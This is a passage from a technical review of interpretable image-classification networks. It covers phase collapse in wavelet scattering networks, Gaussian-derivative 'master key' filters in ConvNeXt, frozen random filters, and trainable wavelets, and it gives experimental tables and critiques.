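Their explanation of why this might be enough starts with what a shift does to a wavelet response. Take stripes that repeat every 8 pixels and a complex wavelet tuned to them, and suppose the response at some point is 3. Moving the stripes by 2 pixels is a quarter of a cycle, which multiplies the response by −i. Shifts of 0, 2, 4 and 6 pixels therefore give the responses

3, −3i, −3, 3i

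The size stays the same and only the phase changes. For other images this is approximately true. If x_τ is the image x moved by τ, and the wavelet ψ has centre frequency ξ and a frequency band of width σ, then at every position

|(x_τ ⋆ ψ) − e^(−iξ·τ)(x ⋆ ψ)| ≤ σ |τ| ‖x‖

The approximation is good when the shift is small compared with 1/σ, which is roughly the size of the wavelet.

Suppose a class contains striped pictures in which all four shifts are equally common. Its average response is zero because the four numbers cancel. A class with fainter stripes, and responses of size 1, also has an average of zero, so the averages don't distinguish the classes. The modulus turns the responses into 3, 3, 3, 3 for the first class and 1, 1, 1, 1 for the second. Soft-thresholding by ½ would turn the first class's responses into 2.5, −2.5i, −2.5, 2.5i, which still average zero.

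The argument assumes that images in a class have the same statistics at every position. Real photographs don't fit this assumption, since the sky is usually at the top and the subject near the centre. Guth and colleagues reply that the assumption only needs to hold locally, over an area larger than the wavelet.

### What happens when thresholding replaces the modulus

The network with the modulus alone had a top-1 error of 35.9% on ImageNet. Guth and colleagues then added a skip connection, which passes each complex response to the next layer alongside its modulus. The error fell to 30.1%, just below ResNet-18's.

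To test whether removing the phase was responsible, they replaced the modulus with functions that keep the phase but reduce the magnitude. They also ran the experiment on an ordinary ResNet-18 without bias terms, where the filters are learned and the sign of a number takes the place of its phase.

| Nonlinearity | CIFAR-10 error, wavelet network | The same with skip connection | ImageNet top-1 error, ResNet-18 without biases |
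|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus or absolute value | 11.7% | 7.7% | 35.3% |
| Soft-thresholding | 36.7% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 40.7% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| Sigmoid | 38.5% | 17.0% | not reported |
| Soft-sign | 39.9% | 19.5% | 49.3% |

Without the skip connection, every function that keeps the phase did worse than the plain scattering transform, which has no learned matrices between its layers and had an error of 27.7%. ResNet-18's filters aren't wavelets, so its result indicates that the effect doesn't depend on the group's own architecture.

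Thresholding helped in the two earlier papers, but those networks also had rectifiers or moduli that removed signs and phases. Guth and colleagues give a theoretical reason why thresholding fails without these operations. After one good thresholding step, most of the remaining randomness is in the phases. If the phases are completely random, no rotation of the coordinates can make the result much sparser, so a second threshold can remove little more.

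Guth and colleagues conclude that removing phase is both necessary and sufficient for separating classes of complex images. Their experiments support "necessary" better than "sufficient", because the network that matches ResNet-18 has a skip connection that lets the phase through, and without it the error is almost six points higher. They suggest that the phase contains useful information about where things are. In the bias-free ResNet-18, an ordinary rectifier also had a lower error than the absolute value (32.6% against 35.3%).

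Learned networks may remove phase too. They could do this approximately by rectifying the responses of four copies of a filter, spaced a quarter of a cycle apart, and adding them up. If the complex response is a + ib, the sum is |a| + |b|, which is between 1 and 1.41 times the modulus. Many of AlexNet's first-layer filters come in pairs that differ mainly in phase.

The simplification again made the network larger. On ImageNet it has 36.0 million learned weights, or 62.8 million with the skip connection, compared with ResNet-18's 11.7 million. On CIFAR-10, the version with the skip connection has 83.1 million weights, about 300 times ResNet-20's 0.27 million, and its error is 7.7%, compared with ResNet-20's 8.8%.

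### What the proofs leave out

Each of these theorems covers a single step, and most assume Gaussian clusters, classes that look the same at every position, or random phases. They show why a modulus or a threshold can help, but none predicts the accuracy of a deep network or proves that the classes get further apart from layer to layer. Zarka and colleagues measured the ratio of the distance between classes to the variation within them on CIFAR-10. It rose from 1.8 to 40 over eight layers, but fell slightly at one of them.

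Most of the improvement over the plain scattering transform depends on the learned matrices, but the theorems establish very little about them. The largest matrices in the phase-collapse network each combine 4,608 channels into 512, using about 2.4 million complex weights. Zarka and colleagues call understanding the properties of their matrices a "major mathematical issue".

On the first of the three tests, the spatial filters are known in every layer, which no earlier hybrid achieved. But from the second layer on, they act on learned mixtures of channels, so their outputs no longer have a plain meaning. The same happens in Cotter and Kingsbury's network, which applies a learned convolution before the wavelets.

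Zarka and colleagues also give no guarantee for the whole network, because they derive no Lipschitz constant for it. They constrained their matrices during training so that the mixing steps barely stretch any distance, but the network rescales each channel by its measured variation, which can enlarge small differences. None of the three papers explains an individual classification.

### The rainbow model of the learned matrices

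Training the same network twice from different random starting points produces two sets of weights that look nothing alike. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) proposed the rainbow model to describe what the two sets have in common. In this model, each row of a learned matrix, which contains the weights of one output channel, is a random draw from a probability distribution, and training shapes only the distribution. In the simplest version, the distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, so a covariance matrix describes it completely.

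Suppose a layer receives a map of vertical stripes and a map of horizontal stripes, and training gives its four output channels the weights

(2.1, −1.9), (−1.4, 1.5), (0.3, −0.4), (−0.9, 0.8)

All four rows lie close to the line through (1, −1), so the layer measures the difference between vertical and horizontal stripes. The covariance matrix shows this as a large variance along (1, −1) and almost none along (1, 1). In the model, the layer has learned the direction (1, −1), while the individual rows depend on the random initialization, so a second training run would give four different rows.

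Because the first layer's channels are random draws, a second training run produces a rotated version of the same outputs, and the next layer's weights have to rotate with them. Guth and colleagues proved that if the layers are infinitely wide, all networks drawn from the same set of distributions compute the same function. The theorem applies to networks sampled from these distributions, so they had to test whether trained networks behave the same way.

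Networks with fixed wavelets and learned channel matrices reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Replacing each layer's trained weights with new random ones that had the same estimated covariance left accuracy about the same, as long as the layers were wide enough. In a smaller network, a layer with 128 channels needed only about 30 directions, and removing the rest of its weights did no harm. PCA on the layer's inputs, which uses no labels, approximated these directions well. This may help explain why PCANet's label-free filters work as well as they do.

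The model is less successful on harder tasks. Guth and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet at several widths and compared the outputs of each layer after rotating them to match as closely as possible. In most layers the outputs became more alike as the width grew, but in the last few the mismatch was still about as large as the outputs. They write that the Gaussian version seems to assume too much for complex tasks at the widths people use in practice.

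Where the model holds, a few dozen directions per layer would contain everything the layer had learned, so inspecting single channels would be largely pointless. A person could read the directions in the first layer, because each is a combination of labelled wavelet channels. In later layers the inputs are themselves random mixtures, so the directions no longer have labels.

### Phase as information

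The phase-collapse account treats phase mainly as a nuisance to remove. Two papers from 2026 show how much useful information phase can contain.

In 1981, Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim combined the Fourier magnitudes of one photograph with the Fourier phases of another, and the result looked like the second photograph. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) repeated the experiment inside four trained classifiers, using 2,488 pairs of images from different classes. At a chosen layer, the procedure keeps the magnitudes from one image, inserts the phases from the other (the signs, if the layer's values are real), and runs the rest of the network.

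In the last block, the prediction followed the image that supplied the phases or signs in 91% of cases for a vision transformer, 88% for ResNet-50, and about 75% for two smaller networks that filter in the Fourier domain. In the two smaller networks, swapping the phases of the raw pixels changed the prediction to the other image's class only about 14% of the time. Replacing each image's magnitudes with an average over many images hardly affected accuracy in any network except ResNet-50. Randomizing the phases instead lowered accuracy to about 2%, where chance is 1%.

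This finding and phase collapse mostly concern different phases, so they conflict less than they seem to. The modulus removes the phase of a single wavelet response, which depends on a stripe's exact position within a few pixels. The resulting map still shows which parts of the picture contain stripes, and the map's Fourier phases describe this layout. Yıldırım also warns that the phases in the four networks are related but not the same quantity.

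ResNet-50 fits the phase-collapse account in one respect. Swapping signs after a rectifier had no effect because no negative values were left, while swapping them just before it gave the 88%. The sign determines whether a channel passes through the rectifier, so after that the information is in the magnitudes. Replacing the magnitudes with averages reduced accuracy to near chance. Yıldırım didn't test a network with fixed wavelets, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the designs in this section. It is consistent with the gain from the skip connection, which suggests that a classifier works best if it can remove some phases and keep others.

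Phase should matter more when a network has to produce a value for every pixel, because every edge must then be in exactly the right place. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (Marrakchi and Matei, 2026) tested this by removing noise from photographs. Fixed wavelets analyse the noisy picture and a learned decoder reconstructs the clean one. Marrakchi and Matei measured quality in decibels; each additional decibel means about 21% less squared error.

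| Method | Quality |
|---|---|
| Wavelets with standard averaging and subsampling | 24.19 dB |
| Wavelets at full resolution | 26.36 dB |
| Full resolution with phase | 27.39 dB |
| The same, with separate channels for size and phase | 27.41 dB |
| BM3D, a hand-designed method from 2007 | 28.57 dB |
| DnCNN, a learned network from 2017 | 29.27 dB |

Full resolution helped most, and adding phase gained another 1.03 dB. When Marrakchi and Matei shuffled the positions of the phases that reach the decoder, performance fell by 1.26 dB. Shuffling the sizes of the responses lowered it by only 0.25 dB, so the decoder relies mostly on the phases for exact positions.

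The paper presents the remaining 1.86 dB gap to DnCNN as a tradeoff for interpretability and provable stability. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BM3D also has no learned filters and still does 1.16 dB better than the network. The paper also claims interpretability only for the wavelets, not the decoder. Unlike in classification, the fixed filters gave no advantage when training data was limited, and the gap to DnCNN grew to 2.81 dB with a tenth of the training images.

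## Eight Gaussian-derivative filters in a modern network

The networks in the previous section separate spatial filtering from channel mixing so that a formula can supply the filters. Many modern networks also separate the two, to save computation, but learn both parts. Researchers can therefore isolate the spatial filters of an accurate learned network and check whether formulas could replace them.

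### Separating space from channels

In an ordinary layer, every filter extends across all incoming channels. With C incoming channels, C outgoing channels and filters k pixels wide and high, the layer has

k²C²

weights. A depthwise-separable layer works in two stages. A depthwise convolution applies one k × k filter to each channel without combining channels, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position. Together they have

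k²C + C²

weights. For k = 7 and C = 384, this reduces 7.2 million weights to about 166,000, of which the spatial filters account for 18,816.

The spatial share is even smaller in ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks from 2022 that competes with vision transformers. Each ConvNeXt block contains one 7 × 7 depthwise convolution and two 1 × 1 convolutions. The first 1 × 1 convolution quadruples the number of channels and the second restores it, so a block with C channels has 49C spatial weights and 8C² mixing weights. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 18 blocks with between 96 and 768 channels, for a total of 6,624 depthwise filters. These filters contain 324,576 weights, about 1.2% of the network's 28 million. The 1 × 1 convolutions in the blocks contain about 26 million.

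### A few shapes at every depth

Beyond the first layers of an ordinary network such as ResNet, the trained filters look like noise. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) found recurring patterns in depthwise filters instead. They collected over a million trained filters of each of two sizes, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to describe each filter by a single number between 0 and 1. When they turned 500 evenly spaced numbers back into filters, the shapes changed gradually along the sequence, and the team identified ten recurring patterns by eye.

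Most of the patterns derive from the Gaussian

G(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one gives a bright spot with a dark surround, which responds to blobs. The first derivative of such a shape responds to edges, and the second derivative responds to thin lines. These patterns appeared in every layer, including the deepest.

The team could assign 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to a pattern, but only 81% in HorNet and 57% in ConvMixer. The criterion was also fairly loose. It accepted a cosine similarity of 0.7, at which the pattern accounts for only about half of the filter's energy (0.7² = 0.49).

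In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, the same group, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, then proposed that depthwise filters tend towards a general set that doesn't depend on the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects. They trained one ConvNeXt on the man-made half, copied its depthwise filters into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest of that network on the natural half. The second network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own filters. In a well-known 2014 experiment, copying the deeper layers of an ordinary network in this way clearly lowered accuracy.

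Shuffling the copied filters across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. Repeating just the first three layers' filters through the rest of the network gave 86.9% again. The placement of filters across layers therefore seems to matter little.

### From 6,624 filters to eight

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set that would do. They took 50 evenly spaced filters from an autoencoder as candidates. For each learned filter f in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, they found the candidate c and the two numbers a and b that minimize

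‖f − (ac + b)‖

and used ac + b in place of f. The number b adds the same amount to all 49 weights, which amounts to adding a plain blur, so each replacement is really a mixture of two known filters.

They then removed candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left and dropped steeply with fewer than eight. After a second search among close variants of the best ten, they settled on eight filters. Replacing all 6,624 filters with these eight, without retraining, lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 76.7%. In the largest version of the network, the same eight replaced nearly 50,000 filters, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8%.

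Training the mixing weights around the eight frozen filters recovered most of the lost accuracy. A 1×1 convolution can absorb the factor a, so the team kept only the bias terms trainable. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny then reached 82.7%. The Large version reached 85.4%, compared with 85.8% for its heavily pretrained counterpart with learned filters. The search for the filters had used only ConvNeXt, but HorNet reached 81.8% with them, compared with 82.3% with its own.

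### Replacing the eight filters with formulas

The eight filters still came from trained networks. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced each one with a formula from scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how images change as they are blurred. The theory derives Gaussian filters and their derivatives from assumptions about how vision should respond to changes such as resizing. These derivations apply to the first layer of a visual system, which receives the image itself, so they don't imply that deeper layers should use the same filters.

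The formulas start from a version of the Gaussian for pixel grids. In one dimension, its weight at n pixels from the centre is

T(n; σ) = e^(−σ²) Iₙ(σ²)

where Iₙ is a modified Bessel function, available in standard mathematical software. Unlike a bell curve sampled at a few pixels, T has a variance of exactly σ² on the grid. The two-dimensional filter is the product of a horizontal and a vertical T, each with its own σ.

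| Filters | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | one-sided difference of T, in four directions | compares a pixel with one neighbour |
| 5 and 6 | centred difference of T, horizontal or vertical | compares the neighbours on either side |
| 7 | the original minus 0.52 times a blurred Laplacian | sharpens |
| 8 | T | blurs slightly |

Filters 1 to 4 are slightly blurred versions of the edge detector [1, −1] from the first section. Filter 8 gives about half its total weight to the central pixel, so it changes a map very little.

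The fits are far from exact. The formula makes the central weight of Filter 1 and the weight one pixel below it equal and opposite, but in the extracted filter they are −0.23 and 0.94. The best value of σ therefore depends on how fit is measured, and Lindeberg and colleagues compared six methods. Four minimized the absolute or squared differences between corresponding weights, with one σ or two. The other two compared how widely the weights spread around the centre, using either the continuous Gaussian or the grid version. They gave weights near the border less influence, because small stray weights there can make a filter seem much wider than it is.

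To choose between the methods, the team put each set of formulas into the trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny without retraining it. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 65.7%, and the method that matched the spread on the grid did best. They then trained the network with that method's formulas frozen. The table shows ImageNet top-1 accuracy, with the trained results averaged over three runs.

| Depthwise filters | Swapped in without retraining | Frozen while the rest trains |
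|---|---|---|
| Learned (the original network) | 83.0% | 82.79% ± 0.09 |
| Eight extracted filters | 76.7% | 82.70% ± 0.02 |
| Eight formulas | 65.7% | 82.55% ± 0.03 |
| Eight random filters | 0.1% | not reported |

The learned network trained all its depthwise filters in both columns. Using the formulas instead lowered accuracy by a quarter of a point, or about 125 of the 50,000 validation images. Training every σ recovered only 0.06 points. In that network, 4,176 of the 6,624 filters only blurred their input, 915 sharpened it, and the rest computed differences.

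A network trained with its own filters loses 17 points when the formulas replace them, so the differences in shape matter. But if the mixing weights can adapt, they compensate for nearly all of these differences.

### How much of the network the formulas explain

Lindeberg and colleagues limit their claim to a reduced version of ConvNeXt. They tested only the Tiny model. The largest ConvNeXt has 660 million weights and is more accurate.

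Their result also depends partly on learned filters. They gave each channel the formula that best matched its filter in a fully trained network. This uses little information, since choosing among eight formulas takes three bits per channel, or about 2.5 kilobytes for all 6,624 channels. The starting values of the other weights are a bigger concern, because they came from a network with ordinary learned filters that had been pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The learned network in the comparison had the same start, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the formulas would do as well without this pretraining.

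The depthwise filters do very well on the test of known components, since a person can name what each one computes at every depth. However, the first layer of ConvNeXt, which turns patches of 4 × 4 pixels into 96 channels, is still learned. The layers that reduce the resolution between stages are also learned, and they have nearly five times as many weights as all the depthwise filters together. The Gaussian-derivative filters therefore act only on learned mixtures of channels, never on the image itself. The same is true of the fixed wavelets in the previous section from the second layer on.

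The formulas don't provide a guarantee for the whole network either. If an image and σ both double in size, the responses of Gaussian derivatives provably stay the same apart from a known factor. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, a 2026 paper, uses Gaussian derivatives to handle changes of size. But ConvNeXt with eight formulas doesn't inherit this property, because each channel has a fixed σ and no matching channel at twice the scale. The experiments also don't explain any single classification.

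### Frozen random filters as a control

In the test without retraining, replacing the learned filters with eight random ones reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Babaiee and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that networks converge to the eight shapes. The result shows that random filters approximate the learned ones poorly. It doesn't show how well a network could do if it trained with random filters from the start, because the mixing weights in the test were still adapted to the original filters.

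Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) ran this kind of control on other networks in *The Power of Linear Combinations*. They left every spatial filter at its random starting values and trained everything else. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 8.2 points in networks that have a 1×1 convolution after the spatial filters, including ResNet-50 and the depthwise-separable MobileNet. ResNet-18 has no such convolution, and its accuracy fell by 35.3 points.

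The reason is that mixing the outputs of several filters is equivalent to applying one mixed filter. Suppose two random filters, (2, 1) and (1, 1), act on the same channel. A 1×1 convolution with the weights 2 and −3 produces

2 × (2, 1) − 3 × (1, 1) = (1, −1)

which is the edge detector again. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this explanation by adding a 1×1 convolution directly after every spatial layer of ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18. An expansion factor sets how many spatial filters feed each output channel. The figures are ImageNet top-1 accuracies from single runs.

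| Expansion factor | Random filters, frozen | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| No added mixing | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |

With enough mixing, frozen random filters came within 0.14 points of the original network. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and a factor of 128, they did slightly better than learned filters (91.89% against 91.60%).

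A 3 × 3 filter spanning C channels has 9C weights, so mixing 9C independent random filters can reproduce any such filter exactly. A layer with C outputs reaches this number at an expansion factor of 9, and the gap in the table almost disappears at 8. At a factor of 64, the mixing can in principle produce every filter that an ordinary layer could learn, and it has about seven times as many learned weights as that layer. These networks still learn spatial filters, but they do so through the mixing weights. Gavrikov and Keuper saw this in the mixed filters of the first layer, where one pattern changed from noise to a Gaussian-like blob as the factor grew.

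### Whether the formula matters

The argument applies only partly to ConvNeXt. Each depthwise filter acts on its own channel, so mixing channels can build a new filter only if several of them contain similar content. Lindeberg and colleagues note the same limit for their own filters. Subtracting the left one-sided difference from the right one gives the second derivative [1, −2, 1], but they say this describes the filters as a population, since no layer combines two filters directly.

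Even so, separable networks work well with random filters. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports that networks that learn only their channel mixing perform nearly as well as fully learned ones. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) found much the same in ConvMixer with impulse filters, which have a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and so only shift a map by a few pixels. Filters of all ones did worse, because they are identical and mixing them can't produce any other shape. The extracted Filter 1 is close to an impulse, with a single dominant weight next to the centre.

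The choice of filter matters more when filters are large. A 7 × 7 filter has 49 weights, so the network must mix more random filters to build a particular shape. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the disadvantage of random filters grows with filter size, and *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) found that it shrinks when the number of channels doubles. The weights of large learned filters vary mostly near the centre, whereas those of standard random filters vary equally at every position.

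In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) corrected this without specifying any individual filter. They drew random filters from a distribution with a closed-form covariance, in which the central weights vary most and neighbouring weights tend to be similar. In some cases, networks with these filters frozen outperformed networks that trained their filters from a standard random initialization. To work well, large filters may therefore need only these statistics and enough variety, which Gaussian derivatives also provide.

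The best evidence that the eight shapes themselves help comes from small datasets. Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt Tiny on 2,040 pictures of flowers and got 75.7% accuracy with learned filters, 81.8% with filters copied from an ImageNet network and 85.1% with the eight frozen filters. On 3,680 pictures of cats and dogs, the corresponding accuracies were 65.4%, 80.1% and 81.8%. Some of this gain may come from freezing the filters rather than from their shapes. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that frozen random filters did well on CIFAR-10 because they restrict the patterns that mixing can form, which prevents overfitting. Training the same networks with frozen random filters would separate the two effects, but neither Babaiee and colleagues nor Lindeberg and colleagues report doing so.

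The formula matters less for interpretability than one might conclude from the accuracy figures. A network can classify well with filters that have no individual meaning, as RandNet, the random-filter version of PCANet, does. If mixing turns (2, 1) and (1, 1) into an edge detector, someone who inspects only the spatial filters will miss it. Named filters are easier to read than random ones, but the 26 million mixing weights determine how the network combines them.

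## Starting from wavelets and training them a little

Lindeberg and colleagues gained almost no accuracy by training the width of every Gaussian filter, probably because the mixing weights around the filters could already compensate for a poor fit. A scattering transform followed by a linear classifier has no such mixing weights, so adjusting the wavelets may help more. Two groups have tried this while keeping the trained filters recognizable. One trains only the few numbers in the wavelet formula, while the other trains every weight but adds a penalty for moving far from the original wavelets.

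### Learning four numbers per wavelet

Gauthier, Thérien and colleagues (2021), in *Parametric Scattering Networks*, kept every filter a Morlet wavelet. They wrote the wavelet as

ψ = e^(−(a² + γ²b²)/2σ²) (e^(iξa) − β)

where a is the position along the direction θ of the wave and b is the position across it. Training can change the direction θ, the frequency ξ, the width σ of the bump and its aspect ratio γ. The constant β again keeps the filter's sum at zero. With two scales and eight directions there are 16 wavelets, and so 64 numbers to learn. In a stricter version, the eight wavelets of each scale share one set of values and stay evenly spaced around the circle, which leaves only eight numbers.

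The standard transform sets these numbers by rule, and training starts from those values. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over ten runs, for different numbers of training images.

| Network | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wavelets, linear classifier | 36.0% | 48.1% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| Trained Morlet wavelets, linear classifier | 37.8% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 69.6% |
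| Every wavelet pixel trained, linear classifier | 32.3% | 47.1% | 51.9% | 64.5% |
| Fixed wavelets, wide ResNet | 43.2% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 92.3% |
| Trained Morlet wavelets, wide ResNet | 43.6% | 63.1% | 70.1% | 93.6% |
| Wide ResNet alone | 38.8% | 63.0% | 71.4% | 96.8% |

Training 64 numbers added four points on the full dataset with a linear classifier, but only 1.3 points with a wide ResNet after the wavelets, since the later layers can adapt too. Keeping the wavelet formula also helps. When Gauthier and colleagues trained every pixel of every wavelet instead, the linear model did worse than with fixed wavelets at every dataset size.

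These networks trained on strongly altered copies of the images, which makes a linear model perform worse when there is plenty of data. Without the strongest alterations, the fixed version reached 70.7% on the full dataset and the trained version 74.9%. Doubling the number of directions then raised the trained version to 77.3% but did not improve the fixed one.

Most of the improvement doesn't require labels. Gauthier and colleagues also trained the wavelets without labels, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. A linear classifier on their outputs reached 68.5% accuracy with all the labels and 52.9% with 500 of them, close to the figures for wavelets trained with labels.

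### A smaller advantage with little data

With 100 images, the trained hybrid beats the wide ResNet by almost five points. With 500, the two are level, and with more the ResNet does better. Oyallon and colleagues had reported a much larger advantage for their fixed hybrid at 500 images.

Their learned network was probably a weak baseline. Researchers typically tune their own method carefully but train the baseline with settings that suit large datasets. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* repeated the comparison after tuning the training settings of both networks, using a version of CIFAR-10 whose test set contains no duplicates of training images. The ordinary network scored 55.2% and the hybrid 53.8%. Their averages across the benchmark's five datasets were 70.2% and 64.8%.

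Gauthier and colleagues found a clearer advantage on other kinds of image. With 1,000 chest X-rays, half from COVID-19 patients, the stricter version with a wide ResNet reached 94.0%, compared with 91.9% for the fixed hybrid and 90.9% for ResNet-50, the better of two learned networks. On KTH-TIPS2, a set of photographs of 11 materials, the trained hybrid reached 69.2% with 1,188 training images, and the wide ResNet alone reached 51.2%. But the fixed hybrid scored 68.8%, so nearly all of that lead came from using wavelets rather than training them.

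The wavelets nevertheless moved further from their starting values on KTH-TIPS2 than on the other two datasets. They became less selective for direction on KTH-TIPS2 and more selective on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays. Gauthier and colleagues suspect this is because recognizing objects depends more on edges than recognizing textures does. A person can still caption every first-order channel after training, because the four numbers give the wavelet's new direction, frequency and shape.

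The scattering transform's Lipschitz bound is less secure after training, because training doesn't enforce the energy condition the bound depends on. Gauthier and colleagues slightly rotated, sheared and enlarged chest X-rays and found that the trained transform's output changed about as much as the fixed one's. This is encouraging, but it covers only the distortions they tried.

Later work has reused the same trainable formula. For example, *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) applies it to radar images.

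### Generic and specific interpretability

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Yanglin Zhang, Anneke von Seeger, Gilad Lerman and Ron Levie let training change all the weights. They first separate two claims people make about networks modelled on an algorithm.

A network has generic algorithmic interpretability if its architecture follows an algorithm whatever its weights are. For example, the layers of the sparse-coding network from the section on fixed wavelets follow the steps of sparse coding whatever the dictionary contains, but knowing this isn't enough to work out what the items in the trained dictionary mean. Zhang and colleagues also place white-box transformers in this group. These are language and vision models whose layers are derived from an optimization problem.

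Specific algorithmic interpretability is the claim that a particular set of weights carries out a known procedure. Suppose a layer slides a two-number filter along a row of pixels, takes absolute values and adds them up. With the weights [1, −1], the layer counts edges. The row 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 gives 2, and a row of eight white pixels gives 0.

If training changes the weights to [0.9, 0.2], the layer still filters, takes absolute values and adds, so the generic description still fits. But the row with the black bar now gives 3.3 and the white row gives 7.7, so the layer mostly measures brightness. If training had stopped at [1.05, −0.97], the rows would give about 2.2 and 0.6, and "counts edges" would still be a fair description.

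Ordinary training can move the weights far from values with a known meaning. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting loss of meaning the algorithmic alignment gap and propose to limit it by keeping the weights near those values.

### A network that begins as a scattering transform

Their known procedure estimates the statistics of a texture. They treat a photograph of gravel as one sample from a random process that could have produced endless others like it. If the process is ergodic, averaging a measurement over all positions in one large picture gives nearly the same result as averaging it over all the possible pictures. Scattering coefficients are averages of this kind, so a single photograph is enough to estimate them. If the coefficients differ between classes, a classifier can use them to tell the textures apart.

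Zhang and colleagues build the scattering transform from ordinary convolutional layers. Each layer has 5 × 5 filters, one for blurring and four wavelets in different directions. Each layer also halves the resolution of its input, so the same filters measure wider stripes at each step. The layers contain weights that can mix neighbouring channels, but these start at zero, so before training the network computes only the scattering transform.

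Training first fits a linear classifier with the filters frozen. It then adjusts everything together to minimize

classification loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖

where θ is the filter weights, θ₀ is their starting values and λ sets how strongly the penalty holds them back. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, had recommended a penalty of this kind for adapting pretrained networks, so that a network wouldn't lose what it had learned from a large collection. Zhang and colleagues anchor theirs to a formula, so they need no outside collection.

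### What the distance bound says

They also give a statistical reason for staying close. Let R be the largest distance that the weights may move and M the number of training images. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network within that distance satisfies

error on new images ≤ training error with margin γ + 4√((R²h ln(4dh)/τ² + ln(6M/δ)) / (M − 1))

A training image counts toward the training error with margin γ unless its correct class outscores every other class by more than γ. The network has d weight matrices, and h is the largest number of rows or columns in any of them. τ is how far the weights can shift with every class score changing by less than γ/4.

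With everything else held constant, the part of the added term that depends on distance grows as R/√M. Halving the distance R therefore reduces this part as much as quadrupling the number of images M. The proof works for any starting point chosen without looking at the training images, including random numbers, so wavelets have an advantage only if a good network lies closer to them than to a random start.

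Zhang and colleagues use the bound as a reason to limit how far the wavelets move during training when images are scarce. They don't calculate it for their trained networks to certify accuracy, because they can measure accuracy directly on held-out images.

A rough calculation suggests that such a certificate would guarantee nothing useful. With 3,000 training images, a 5% chance of failure and six weight matrices of at most 100 by 100, the added term is above 1, so the bound allows any error rate, unless R is less than about half of τ. But weights that move by less than τ can't change any score by as much as γ/4, so the network would have to give almost the same scores as it did before its filters moved. The supporting proof that scores are stable is also for a simpler network, without the mixing between channels.

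### Results on four collections

The experiments used DTD (47 kinds of texture), EuroSAT (satellite images of ten types of land), MINC-2500 (materials photographed in everyday settings) and SuroTex (textures from everyday surroundings). Zhang and colleagues left out CUReT because fixed scattering already does so well on it.

They compared their network with three others: the same architecture with random initialization, the fixed scattering transform, and Zarka and colleagues' network, which has fixed wavelets and learned channel mixing. All four end in a linear classifier. The table shows test accuracy with the smallest and full training sets.

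| Training images | Random start | Fixed scattering | Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | Learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 6 per class | 11.1% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 6.9% |
| DTD, all | 34.1% | 35.4% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 21.9% |
| EuroSAT, 8 or 9 per class | 45.4% | 27.8% | 64.8% | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| EuroSAT, all | 92.0% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| MINC-2500, 4 per class | 11.9% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
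| MINC-2500, all | 55.4% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 69.6% |
| SuroTex, 1 per class | 49.0% | 34.7% | 60.1% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| SuroTex, all | 98.8% | 94.6% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 99.5% |

The fine-tuned network did best on every collection with the fewest training images, though on MINC-2500 its lead over learned mixing was smaller than the variation between runs. As the training set grew, its lead over a random start shrank from 19 points to 2.5 on EuroSAT and from 11 points to almost nothing on SuroTex. The lead over a random start persisted on DTD, but even the full DTD training set has only 64 images per class.

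On MINC-2500, the network with learned mixing caught up with the fine-tuned one at 1% of the training data, led by 7.5 points at 5% and finished 12 points ahead. Materials in everyday scenes fit the texture model least well, so a network has to learn more that the wavelets don't provide. The network with learned mixing also had 9.5 million weights on this collection, while the fine-tuned one had 2.6 million.

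The randomly started network was again a somewhat weak baseline. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added ordinary weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. With 10% of MINC-2500, this raised the randomly started network from 33.9% to 41.6%, slightly above the fine-tuned network's 40.7%. On DTD, the same penalty made the randomly started network much worse.

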